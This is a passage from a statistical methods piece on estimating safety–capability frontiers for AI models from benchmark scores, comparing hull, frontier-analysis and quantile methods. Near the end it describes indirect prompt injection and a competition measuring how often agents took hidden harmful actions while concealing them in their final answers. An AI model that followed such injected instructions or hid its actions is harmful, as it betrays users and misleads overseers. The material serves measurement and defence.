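q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. They fit it by minimising the pinball loss, which charges 0.98r for a model that scores r above the curve and 0.02r for one that scores r below it. Leaving a model above the curve costs 49 times as much as leaving one the same distance below, so the curve settles near the top of the scatter. (They use a slightly smoothed version of the loss.)

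They give several reasons for estimating a high quantile instead of the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with the number of models, even if nothing else changes, and some levels of compute have far more models than others. It can also depend on one suspicious result. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 0.36. A quantile curve can be checked against new models, about 2% of which should score above it.

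Zhang and colleagues checked this by dividing the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitting each curve to one period and testing it on the next. The calibration errors below are in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. The pinball losses are multiplied by 1,000.

| Curve | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
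|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.23 |
| Separate constant in each compute bin | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.00 |
| Monotone spline | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.93 |

The bins had the lowest calibration error in the period used to fit them, but the sigmoid did better on later models. The spline, which can take many more shapes, was only about as good as the sigmoid. This is decent evidence that a simple curve is enough for these data.

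An average error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models are supposed to score above the curve. Having too few models above the curve can produce an error of at most 2 points, so an average of 2.2 means that in some places more than 4% of later models scored above it.

On four of the six benchmarks, the overall share of later models below the curve stayed within two points of 98%. The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where too many newer models scored above the old curve. This drift can be large. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated attainable score on these problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52.

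Zhang and colleagues found that later training adds a lot to a base model's scores on mathematics and instruction following, but little to its scores on knowledge tests. Safety may behave more like mathematics, since developers do much of their safety work in this later training. A safety–capability frontier could therefore move quickly as methods improve, and a curve fitted to last year's models may well be too low.

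Even in this data set, no base model with at least ten derived models in a single period before October 2024 had between 14 and 70 billion parameters. A smooth curve of score against size would therefore have hardly any data to support it in that range. To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues also tested later models only at levels of compute that appear in both periods, so their results offer no evidence about how well a sigmoid predicts the scores of models larger than those used to fit it.

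### Why quantile curves fail with eight models

With eight models, the expected number above a 0.98 quantile curve is 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. Even if the curve were exactly right, there would be an 85% chance that no model scored above it, so an analyst couldn't tell a good curve from one that is 20 points too high. An analyst would need 50 models to expect one above the curve, and several hundred to check the curve separately at several capability levels.

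Fitting a 0.98 quantile to eight models is possible, but the result is an envelope. Leaving E above the line would cost far more than raising the line above all the models, so the best straight line has no model above it. Among such lines, the pinball loss selects the one that is lowest at the average capability. That average is 61.6, between C and E, so the line runs through C and E:

s = 91 − (3/14)(c − 48)

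This line gives a safety of 85.9 at capability 72 and 80.9 at capability 95, nearly 15 points above H. Any quantile from about 0.88 upwards gives the same line, so the choice of 0.98 has no effect.

The estimate is also very unstable. Removing B, which C and E both dominate, raises the average capability to 64.4. This average lies between E and H, so the best line now runs through those two models. The estimate at capability 95 then falls from 80.9 to 62.1, even though B provides no evidence about what is attainable there. A sigmoid would not solve this problem, since it has four parameters to estimate from eight models.

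### Choosing the next model to test

The best way to deal with a gap is to test a model inside it. Zhang and colleagues have a method for choosing models when testing all of them would be too expensive. It starts with the models that have the least and the most training compute, plus up to two near the steepest part of the curve. After fitting an initial curve to these, it repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

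1. For each remaining model that the budget allows, calculate how much testing it would reduce the average variance of the fitted curve.
2. Add a bonus for models at levels of compute where few models have been chosen so far.
3. Divide the total by the cost of the test, which they take to be proportional to the model's size.
4. Add the model with the highest result.

With about 20% of the full testing budget, the method recovers nearly the same curves as testing every model, and on two benchmarks 5% is enough. It doesn't use the scores of candidate models, so it can't favour models that happened to do well.

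The bonus is essential for a small set of models. Suppose an analyst assumes the relationship is linear and wants to reduce the regression line's average variance between capability 30 and 90. A new model at capability 72 would reduce it by 7%, one at 90 by 12% and one at 30 by 15%. Based on variance alone, the analyst would add another weak model like A, because points near the ends of a straight line help most in estimating it. The gap gets no special weight in this calculation because the line is assumed to be correct there.

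The bonus for adding a model to a group that already has n is log(n + 1 + ε) − log(n + ε), where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.01, the bonus is 4.6 for the first model in a group and 0.7 for the second. If each group spans ten points of capability, only the 70–80 group is empty, so a large enough weight on the bonus puts the next test in that gap.

Another approach is to bound where the frontier could lie. *ROBBO* (2025), a method for engineering design problems with two goals, calculates upper and lower bounds on every Pareto front compatible with the points found so far. It then uses the distance between the bounds to choose the next point, so that the worst-case uncertainty shrinks quickly.

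If the undominated models among the eight are exactly on the attainable frontier, and the frontier never rises with capability, then between any two neighbours it must lie between their safety scores. The gap between those scores is 3 points from A to C, 3 from C to E, 18 from E to F and 4 from F to H, so the next model should have a capability between those of E and F. A model on the frontier at capability 72 with a safety score of 79 would split the 18-point gap into two 9-point gaps.

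The engineering version assumes that each new point is on the true front, but a newly tested AI model may be far below it. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, which may only reflect carelessness by the developer. If the new model scored 85 at capability 72, the free disposal hull there would rise by 15 points. If it scored 65, F would dominate it and the hull wouldn't change.

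For an envelope, the most useful model to add is one that falls in the gap and comes from a developer with a good safety record, ideally the developer of E. If no such model exists, the analyst may be able to run E with more reasoning effort or better tools, but would have to measure both capability and safety again under the new settings. Choosing models by their developer's safety record would not suit SFA, which needs a representative sample to estimate the average shortfall.

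### Beyond the most capable model

If model H, with capability 90 and safety 66, is on the frontier, and the frontier never rises as capability increases, then attainable safety at capability 95 is at most 66. These assumptions don't give a lower bound.

Assuming that the frontier is concave lowers the upper bound but gives no lower bound. A concave curve through E and H must fall at least as steeply after H as it did on average between them. The extended hull's 62.1 is therefore the highest safety such a curve allows at capability 95, though it is easy to mistake for a central estimate. The true value could be much lower, or it could be higher if H is below the frontier.

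Hiding the most capable models and predicting their scores is a useful test of extrapolation. The table compares predictions for capability 90 with H's actual score of 66.

| Models used | Last segment of the convex hull, extended | Regression line |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| A to G | 47.5 | 63.3 |

Extrapolating the hull from the five least capable models (A through E) gives a safety of 82 for H, 16 points more than it achieved. With F and G added, the estimate is 18.5 points too low. Without H, G is the most capable model and therefore undominated, so the hull ends with the very steep segment from F to G. The regression line does better because it uses more models, but when fitted to A through E it still overestimates H's safety by almost ten points, even though it describes the average model rather than the safest.

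The invented data can't show how large such errors usually are, but the same test works on real models. If a method can't predict the last few releases from earlier ones, there is little reason to trust its prediction for the next one. A success is weaker evidence than a failure, because with so few models a method may predict correctly by luck.

Comparing several methods can't replace this test. The three regression-based lines in the first table are parallel, so they differ by 9.2 points at every capability level, even though the uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

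### How to draw the curve

The following rules are conventions and not statistical results, but they prevent the most misleading plots:

- Draw a solid line between neighbouring undominated models only if their safety scores differ by less than about two standard errors of the difference. This allows a solid line from A to E and from F to H. E and F differ by far more, so the line should break there. The width of the gap alone is a poor guide, because A and C are almost as far apart in capability as E and F.
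- Shade the gap between the two scores, here from 70 to 88, instead of drawing one curve through it, and add a note that neither edge is a strict limit.
- If a decision requires a single number inside the gap, give the range beside it and name the assumption that produced the number. "About 80, if the service can mix E and H" is much more useful than "80".
- Mark each model's family, and don't join models from different families with a solid line when the question is about training a single model.
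- Stop the curve at the most capable model. If someone needs an estimate slightly beyond it, put the figures from several methods in a table, along with the results of the hidden-model test.
- Write the date of the newest model on the plot, since better methods can raise the whole frontier.

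## What simulation studies show about choosing a method

Nobody can check which estimate is closest to the attainable frontier with real data, so economists test estimators on simulated firms. They choose a frontier, generate firms that fall short of it by random amounts, add noise, and compare each method's estimates with the true values. These Monte Carlo studies mostly measure errors in estimated efficiency, which is a firm's output as a share of what it could have produced.

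### Accuracy as noise increases

Krüger (2011), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Old and New Frontier Methods*, compared most of the methods covered so far. Krüger simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 firms that turn capital and labour into one output, and drew the noise 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives the results for 50 firms with a shortfall spread (σᵤ) of 0.2, which makes average efficiency about 0.86. A noise level (σᵥ) of 0.05 means that luck typically changes output by about 5%.

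| Method | Mean error, noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 | Rank correlation with true efficiency, noise 0.05 | Noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFA | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| DEA, variable returns | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.112 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Corrected least squares | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Free disposal hull | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Order-m | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
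| Order-α | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

For comparison, someone who knew the median efficiency and assigned it to every firm would have a mean error of about 0.08. At the highest noise level, no method has a lower mean error, although SFA and DEA still provide some information about how the firms rank.

Noise hardly affects the free disposal hull because two errors offset each other. With two inputs, a firm's benchmark can only come from firms that use no more of either input. These are about 12 of the other 49 firms, and they tend to be smaller. The hull is therefore too low, and most firms look more efficient than they are. Noise raises the hull, which brings the average estimate closer to the truth, but it also makes individual estimates less reliable, as the falling rank correlation shows.

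This also explains the poor results for the two partial frontiers, order-m and order-α, which lower a frontier that was already too low. Order-m gets worse with more firms, going from 0.126 with 50 firms to 0.167 with 200 at the lowest noise level, probably because Krüger kept m at 25 throughout.

SFA leads partly because Krüger discarded every sample with wrong skewness, in which SFA would have estimated no shortfall. Judging by Simar and Wilson's figures, these could be about a quarter of samples at the highest noise level. Rating every firm fully efficient gives an error of about 0.14, so including those samples might raise SFA's error from 0.083 to roughly 0.10, about the same as the free disposal hull's and slightly below DEA's.

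Krüger also drew the firms' inputs and shortfalls once per setting and varied only the noise across the 1,000 repetitions. The repetitions therefore show little about how results would differ for another set of firms.

Krüger also ran an experiment relevant to suspiciously high benchmark scores, multiplying the output of 5% of firms by a random factor between 1 and 1.5. At the lowest noise level, the error of corrected least squares rose from 0.059 to 0.156, because one firm sets the height of the whole curve. DEA's error rose from 0.046 to 0.063, and SFA's barely changed.

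### The ratio of shortfall to noise

In *When, Where and How to Perform Efficiency Estimation*, Badunenko, Henderson and Kumbhakar (2011) found that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio λ = σᵤ/σᵥ. They compared a flexible form of SFA, which replaces the straight line with a smooth curve, with a form of DEA that uses subsampling to correct for the small number of firms. The next table shows their median results over 2,000 samples of 50 firms. We converted their rank correlations into the share of firm pairs that each method orders correctly.

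| True λ | Pairs in right order, SFA | Pairs in right order, DEA | Coverage of 95% intervals, SFA | Coverage of 95% intervals, DEA | Median estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 80% | 92% | 72% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 72% | 65% | 92% | 46% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% | 78% | 22% | 1.2 |

When λ is 5, both methods work well. DEA's typical error in efficiency is 0.005, compared with 0.013 for SFA, although SFA ranks the firms slightly better. When λ is near 1, DEA is more accurate for the most efficient firms and SFA for the rest. Both identify the best and worst firms fairly well but rank those in the middle poorly. When λ is 0.2, the rankings are barely better than chance. The typical error is 0.038 for SFA and 0.058 for DEA, both much larger than the average shortfall of 0.008. Badunenko and colleagues advise against estimating efficiency with either method in that case.

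Adding firms can reduce the coverage of DEA's intervals. When λ is 1, coverage falls from 46% with 50 firms to 24% with 200, because each additional firm is another chance for a lucky result to raise the frontier.

Nieswand and Seifert (2017), in *Environmental Factors in Frontier Estimation*, also found that the balance between noise and shortfall mattered most for accuracy. They used 200 scenarios to test newer forms of SFA and DEA that adjust for operating conditions.

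Badunenko and colleagues recommend estimating λ first and then choosing a method, but the last column of the table shows that the estimate can be far too high. With 50 firms, a true λ of 0.2 typically produces an estimate of 1.2, and a true λ of 1 produces 1.6. An analyst could easily mistake a hopeless case for a moderately good one. Badunenko and colleagues also discarded samples with the wrong skewness, so the estimates would be even less dependable in practice.

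Their applications to real data also show that the choice of method can nearly reverse the rankings. For 81 power plants, with an estimated λ of 4.1, SFA and DEA gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.81. For about 3,200 Norwegian forest owners, with an estimated λ of 1.2, the correlation was −0.79. At least one method must therefore be badly wrong about which owners are best and worst, even though the simulations suggested that both could identify them fairly well.

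Benchmark analysts are in a better position because they know the item noise. For the eight models, σᵤ is about 6.9 points and σᵥ about 2.8, so λ is about 2.5. The 95% interval found earlier for the residual variance corresponds to a λ between about 1.5 and 7.5, because eight models are too few to determine the scatter precisely. If the true noise variance were twice as large, the central estimate of λ would fall to 1.3.

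Testers can also raise the ratio by adding items. With 800 items per model instead of 200, λ would be about 5, the level at which both methods worked well with 50 firms.

### Removing noise before drawing the hull

*Mitigation effect on the efficiency mismeasurement of deterministic data envelopment analysis* (Oh and Shin, 2026) tests a way of combining SFA and DEA. The method uses SFA to estimate the noise in each firm's output, subtracts it and runs DEA on the corrected data. In simulations with 100 firms, plain DEA was more accurate than the combined method only when σᵥ/σᵤ was below about 0.15 (λ above about 6.7). With 30 firms, the correction still gave significantly better results than plain DEA in over 60% of scenarios.

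The correction helps if the average squared error of the noise estimates is smaller than the variance of the noise. When there is very little noise, the correction can easily add more error than it removes.

For the eight models, σᵥ/σᵤ is about 0.40, within the range where the correction helped. However, standard SFA attributes all their scatter to noise, so subtracting its noise estimates would put every model exactly on the regression line. The SFA fit with known noise gives more sensible corrections. It estimates that E scored 4.9 points too high, C 1.6 too high, and G 1.7 too low. These corrections lower the convex hull at capability 72 from 80.1 to 77.0.

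Almost all of this change comes from E, whose correction is more than two of its standard errors. Luck that large is possible, but the frontier might instead bend at E in a way the straight line can't fit. The corrected hull is therefore a useful check, but there is no strong reason to prefer it to the original.

### StoNED

Another way to combine the methods is StoNED, short for stochastic nonparametric envelopment of data. *pyStoNED* (2021), which describes a software package for it, lists four steps:

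1. Fit an average curve by least squares, requiring only a general shape such as concavity.
2. Estimate the mean shortfall from the residuals.
3. Raise the curve by that amount.
4. Estimate each unit's shortfall from its distance to the raised curve.

The first step does not require choosing a formula, which SFA does. The second step allows for noise, which DEA assumes is absent, but it usually relies on skewness, as standard SFA does.

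Andor and Hesse (2014) compared StoNED with SFA and DEA. The working-paper version, *The StoNED Age*, calls one form of StoNED a promising alternative to SFA when the data are noisy, but says SFA and DEA remain the main rivals when there is no noise. In Nieswand and Seifert's summary of the findings, SFA performed best overall, and StoNED did well with noise but tended to place the frontier too low.

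For the eight models, the best concave curve is two straight lines that meet at E, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.74. The next table compares it with SFA's straight line and with the isotonic fit, which *pyStoNED* also allows as a first step. In each case, skewness determines how far the curve rises.

| First-stage curve | Skewness of residuals | Points added | Frontier at capability 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
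| Straight line | +0.42 | 0 | 73.6 |
| Concave curve | −0.43 | 4.4 | 79.9 |
| Isotonic staircase | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Allowing one bend changes the sign of the skewness and raises the estimate by more than six points. The isotonic residuals have no skewness because the algorithm pooled six of the eight models into pairs. Two scores are always equally far from their average, so pairs can't show the direction in which the shortfalls are skewed.

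The figure of 79.9 is close to the convex hull's 80.1, but this agreement is weak evidence. With only eight models, none of the three skewness values in the table is clearly different from zero.

### Evidence on small samples

Banker, Gorr and Gadh (1993) used the smallest samples in these comparisons, with 25 to 200 simulated firms. DEA was "surprisingly accurate" with 25 firms in every case they tried. A regression method did better with 50 or more firms when the shortfalls followed the standard distribution, while DEA did better with all the other distributions. Neither was satisfactory when the noise was large enough to change output by about 40% either way.

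Krüger points out that this study used only five repetitions, far too few for precise comparisons. Banker and colleagues call the regression method corrected least squares, but Krüger says it is actually SFA. Banker and colleagues report that the method treated deviations as either entirely noise or entirely shortfall, as maximum likelihood did with the eight models.

According to Krüger's review of earlier work, a 2007 study by Van Biesebroeck also found that DEA tended to do better in small samples with little noise, and SFA in larger samples with more noise. In *The Quantile Regression Approach to Efficiency Measurement*, Liu, Laporte and Ferguson (2007) found that neither method was clearly better with 100 firms. They suggest a line through the 80th percentile as an alternative. For the eight models, this line runs through C and H, with only E above it, and gives a safety of 76.7 at capability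 72.

None of these studies tests a sample as small as eight units. In *Internal Meta-Analysis for Monte Carlo Simulations* (2023), Andor, Bernstein and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of efficiency methods and found that the most common sample sizes were 50, 100 and 200. They also warn that researchers choose the simulated conditions somewhat arbitrarily and that the results depend on them. A newer SFA study, *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors* (2026), used 500 observations and noted that applications tend to have many more.

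Some of the findings probably still apply to eight models. When shortfall is small relative to noise, shortfall rankings should be unreliable at any sample size, because adding models doesn't reduce the noise in each model's own score. SFA's advantage should also shrink with fewer models, because SFA estimates shortfall from the shape of the scatter. In a small set, lucky scores affect DEA less, but a shortage of good models affects it more.

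The comparison between DEA and the free disposal hull is harder to apply. Most of Krüger's frontiers satisfy DEA's convexity assumption, and using two inputs puts the free disposal hull at a disadvantage it wouldn't have with a single capability score. When Krüger made output rise more than proportionally with inputs, which violates convexity, DEA's error at the lowest noise level increased only from 0.046 to 0.049. So mild violations may not matter much, but Krüger didn't test a sudden drop in this experiment like the one that might follow E.

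The simulated inputs were also spread evenly over their range, so none of these results show which method is best inside a large gap.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines the simulation results with the earlier points about mixtures and gaps. Its cut-offs are rough judgements, particularly for fewer than 25 models.

1. Estimate the ratio of shortfall to noise using the known item noise, as for the eight models. If the ratio is below about 1, or if item noise alone could explain all the scatter, test more items before ranking models by shortfall. If it is above about 5, noise is a minor concern. In between, report a noise-corrected estimate beside the main one.
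2. Count the models, treating close variants from one developer as a group. With fewer than about 25, use an envelope as the main estimate and SFA with known noise as the check. With 50 or more, SFA and StoNED become reasonable main methods, provided that the skewness has the right sign or the noise is known. High quantiles need several hundred models.
3. Decide whether a mixture of models is a meaningful answer. If it is, use the convex hull. If the question is about one model, or about attackers who can retry, use the free disposal hull.
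4. Check whether the capability level lies in a gap or beyond the most capable model. In a gap, report the range between the neighbouring undominated models for a single-model question. Beyond the last model, an envelope gives no estimate.

The eight models have a ratio of about 2.5 and are too few for stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) to be the main method, so we take our answers from envelopes and use a noise-corrected figure as a check.

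| Question | Envelope | Noise-corrected check | Answer to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a single model at capability 62 | 88 | 84.3 | 84 to 88 |
| Average safety of a service at capability 72 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 77 to 80 |
| Safety of a single model at capability 72 | 70 | 79.1, if the frontier is a straight line | 70 to 88 |
| Safety of a single model at capability 95 | none | 67.2, if the frontier is a straight line | no estimate |

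These ranges show how much the answer depends on the method and are not confidence intervals. In the third row, for example, the lower end is F's score, which has a standard error of 3.2 points. The service in the second row is easier to assess because a developer who has both E and H can build the mixture and test it.

B, D and G have the three largest estimated shortfalls under both hulls and under SFA with known noise. D has the largest under both hulls, but G has the largest under SFA. An analyst can reasonably say that all three developers probably had room for improvement, but shouldn't single one out as the worst.

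Regulators sometimes need a fixed rule for when methods disagree about a unit. Badunenko and colleagues describe how the German energy regulator ran both SFA and DEA on network operators and used whichever efficiency score was higher for each firm, which protects firms from penalties caused by a poor estimate. For AI safety, the same rule would give developers the benefit of the doubt and could hide real shortfalls, so it is better to publish both estimates.

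## Two published sets of models, analysed and reported

Real scores have complications that the scores for the eight invented models did not. HearsayBench, the test of advice to people in constrained circumstances, covers 15 models, but one automated judge scored them all. A 2026 prompt injection competition collected over 270,000 attempts against 13 models, but the attempts were far from independent.

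### HearsayBench: one model sets the frontier

Iranmanesh and colleagues scored each model from 1 to 5 on 400 scenarios. Their Capability score measures whether the person could actually follow the advice, so the table calls it feasibility. Physical safety is low if following the advice could lead to arrest or violence. Social safety is low if the advice treats an imposed harm as a personal problem or tells the person to put up with it. The last column is the mean of the two safety scores.

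| Model | Feasibility | Physical safety | Social safety | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.63 | 3.08 | 2.74 | 2.91 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 3.60 | 3.08 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.11 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3.02 | 2.89 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
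| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 2.95 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.51 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 2.67 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.97 | 2.22 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.74 | 2.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.57 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| LFM2-24B | 1.51 | 2.19 | 1.62 | 1.91 |

GPT-6.1-Sol dominates the other 14 models, so the free disposal hull is a flat line at 3.08 that ends at feasibility 4.17. The convex hull is the same line, because there is no second frontier model to interpolate to. The choice of estimator therefore makes no difference here, although it mattered a lot for the invented models.

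The front depends heavily on which models are included. Without GPT-6.1-Sol, it falls from Kimi-K2.6 to Gemini-3.1-Pro, as noted in the first section. Removing any of the other 14 models doesn't change it.

| Feasibility | Both hulls, all 15 models | Free disposal hull without GPT-6.1-Sol | Convex hull without GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 3.40 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 2.98 |
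| 3.63 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 4.17 | 3.08 | none | none |

At feasibility 3.11, the estimate is about 3.1 with or without GPT-6.1-Sol, but some rankings of shortfall depend on that model. With all 15 models, Claude-Opus-4.8 is 0.22 points below the hull and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 is 0.13 below. Without GPT-6.1-Sol, the order reverses, with Opus 0.05 below and Sonnet 0.11.

### How much of this is noise

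The paper gives 95% intervals for averages over all 15 models, but no error bars for individual models. On the 236 scenarios about law and public policy, these intervals are ±0.14 for physical safety and ±0.11 for social safety. Multiplying by √236 and dividing by 1.96 gives standard deviations across scenarios of about 1.1 and 0.9 points. A single model's average safety over 400 scenarios therefore probably has a standard error of at least 0.04, and 0.05 is a reasonable guess. If the correlation between two models' scenario results is 0.5, the difference between their averages also has a standard error of about 0.05.

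Kimi-K2.6's lead of 0.15 over Gemini-3.1-Pro is then about three standard errors. GPT-6.1-Sol's lead of 0.02 over Kimi-K2.6 is less than half a standard error, and the probability that GPT-6.1-Sol is actually safer is only about two in three. GPT-6.1-Sol's lead also depends on the mix of scenarios. Both models score 3.09 on the 341 scenarios about social and institutional barriers, and GPT-6.1-Sol scores higher only on the 57 about environmental and personal barriers.

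If Kimi-K2.6 is in fact slightly safer, it belongs on the front too. This would hardly matter to a user, because choosing it would mean giving up 1.06 points of feasibility for a safety gain that is probably below 0.1.

The decision procedure also requires the ratio of shortfall to noise. A straight line fitted to the 11 models with feasibility above 2.6 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.12. Subtracting the noise variance, as for the invented models, gives a ratio of about 3.7, so a noise-corrected figure should accompany the main one. For two equally safe models with standard errors of 0.05, the higher score is too high by at most 0.03 on average. The estimate to report is therefore 3.05 to 3.08.

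These calculations leave out errors by the judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, which is also one of the 15 models. Iranmanesh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rescore a subset of the answers, and the two judges' scores were within one point of each other 90% of the time. This agreement supports large differences between models, but it is weak evidence for differences of 0.02 or even 0.15. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to one developer's style, adding scenarios won't remove the bias.

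### A trade-off that the average hides

On physical safety, GPT-6.1-Sol leads by 0.36 points and dominates every other model. On social safety, it ranks seventh, and the front consists of Kimi-K2.6 (3.07), Gemini-3.1-Pro (2.74) and GPT-6.1-Sol (2.68). The convex hull runs straight from Kimi-K2.6 to GPT-6.1-Sol, passing 0.14 points above Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The front still slopes downward if any one model is removed. Without Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4 is the safest model on the front, with a score of 2.89. That is 0.21 points above GPT-6.1-Sol, probably about four standard errors. The social front is therefore better evidence of a trade-off than anything in the average scores, although the same judge produced its scores.

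One possible explanation is that more detailed advice has more chances to misread the person's social position. Iranmanesh and colleagues similarly suggest that the four weakest models may avoid recommending dangerous actions because their answers are thin and generic. If this is right, part of the slope reflects how detailed the answers are rather than how careful they are.

### Steps within a family

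The table shows how each score changes between models from the same developer.

| From | To | Feasibility | Physical safety | Social safety | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Claude-Opus-4.8 | +0.71 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.61 | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash | +0.58 | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol | +1.42 | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.49 |
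| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | +0.40 | −0.01 | +0.19 | +0.09 |

Only the step from Claude Sonnet to Claude Opus gains feasibility and loses average safety, and the loss of 0.09 is less than two standard errors. The scores support the conclusion that Opus gives much more usable advice than Sonnet, with no sign that it is safer. They don't show that gaining feasibility required giving up 0.09 points of safety, because both models lie below the frontier and Anthropic could presumably have improved both scores at once.

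Iranmanesh and colleagues head their discussion of these results with the claim that safety does not follow capability. Across all 15 models, however, the rank correlation between feasibility and average safety is 0.87, and the four weakest models account for much of it. Among the eight models with feasibility above 2.9, the correlation is 0.16, and it falls to −0.26 without GPT-6.1-Sol. The claim is reasonable for the stronger models, as the paper's scatter plot suggests, but eight models are too few to establish it.

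### The same safety scores on another axis

A true safety–capability frontier requires a measure of general ability in place of feasibility. Epoch AI's capability index covers ten of the 15 models, but not GPT-6.1-Sol, which is newer than the models listed there. With this index on the horizontal axis, five of the ten are undominated.

| Undominated model | Capability index | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
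| Kimi-K2.6 | 151.4 | 3.06 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 153.4 | 2.95 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 155.1 | 2.91 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 158.3 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 2.59 |

The front falls steadily and keeps falling whichever model the analyst removes. GPT-5.5, which ranks tenth of 15 on feasibility, is now at the capable end. But adding GPT-6.1-Sol could flatten the curve again. It has the highest safety score, so it would dominate all ten models if its index is above 158.6, as one might expect from a later OpenAI model.

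The order of the models along the axis is also uncertain. Kimi-K2.6's interval on the index is 148.6 to 158.0 and GPT-5.5's is 156.4 to 165.9, so the intervals overlap even for the models at the two ends of the front. Many of the index scores come from runs at high reasoning effort, which may not match the settings used for the safety scores.

A leave-one-out check therefore can't replace checking the axis. The downward slope on general ability passes that check among these ten models, but adding an eleventh could still make it disappear.

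### The prompt-injection competition

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

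The paper's text gives overall success rates for five of the 13 models and shows the rest in a chart. Safety scores in the table are 100 minus these rates, and the table also includes the index from Epoch AI.

| Model | Capability index | Attacks that succeeded | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 0.5% | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 1.0% | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 8.5% | 91.5 |
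| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 4.8% | 95.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 1.3% | 98.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 dominates the other four models, so the hull is flat at 99.5. If we remove it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dominates the remaining three, and the hull drops by only half a point but ends at 146.9 on the capability index. The absence of a visible trade-off is less fragile here than in HearsayBench, but it still depends on one developer's models. If we remove all three Claude models, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro form a front that falls 3.7 points over 0.1 points on the capability index. This steep slope is an artefact of the two models having almost the same capability.

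Opus 4.5 also had the lowest success rate of all 13 models. Among the models with an index score, only GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.1 (149.8) rank above it, and their leads of less than half a point are small compared with the intervals, which are about nine points wide. So Opus 4.5 either dominates all of these models or shares the front with one or both GPT models. There is no measurable trade-off in these data.

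The correlation points the same way but is weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test GPQA, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). Since a high success rate means low safety, the correlation between capability and safety is +0.31. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.74, so the average trend could still be a moderate trade-off.

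The science scores are noisy. Epoch AI measured Grok 4 at 87.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8 and GPT-5 at 84.5, with standard errors of 2.0 to 2.6 points. These errors are too large to rank the three models reliably, so an analyst who relies on GPQA alone could easily put the wrong model at the capable end.

### Why 12,000 attempts are fewer than they seem

Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. If these were independent, the binomial formula would put the standard error of their success rate at 0.06 points, and the uncertainty on the safety axis would be negligible. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they could reuse what had worked on one model against another.

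Suppose 50 people made all 12,000 attempts, 240 each, and the correlation between the outcomes of one person's attempts was 0.05. The variance would be 1 + 239 × 0.05, or about 13, times the binomial variance, and the standard error would be 0.23 points. If the same held for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the half-point difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 0.4, compared with 0.11 from the binomial formula. The 0.05 is invented, but even a correlation that small would make a seemingly clear difference doubtful.

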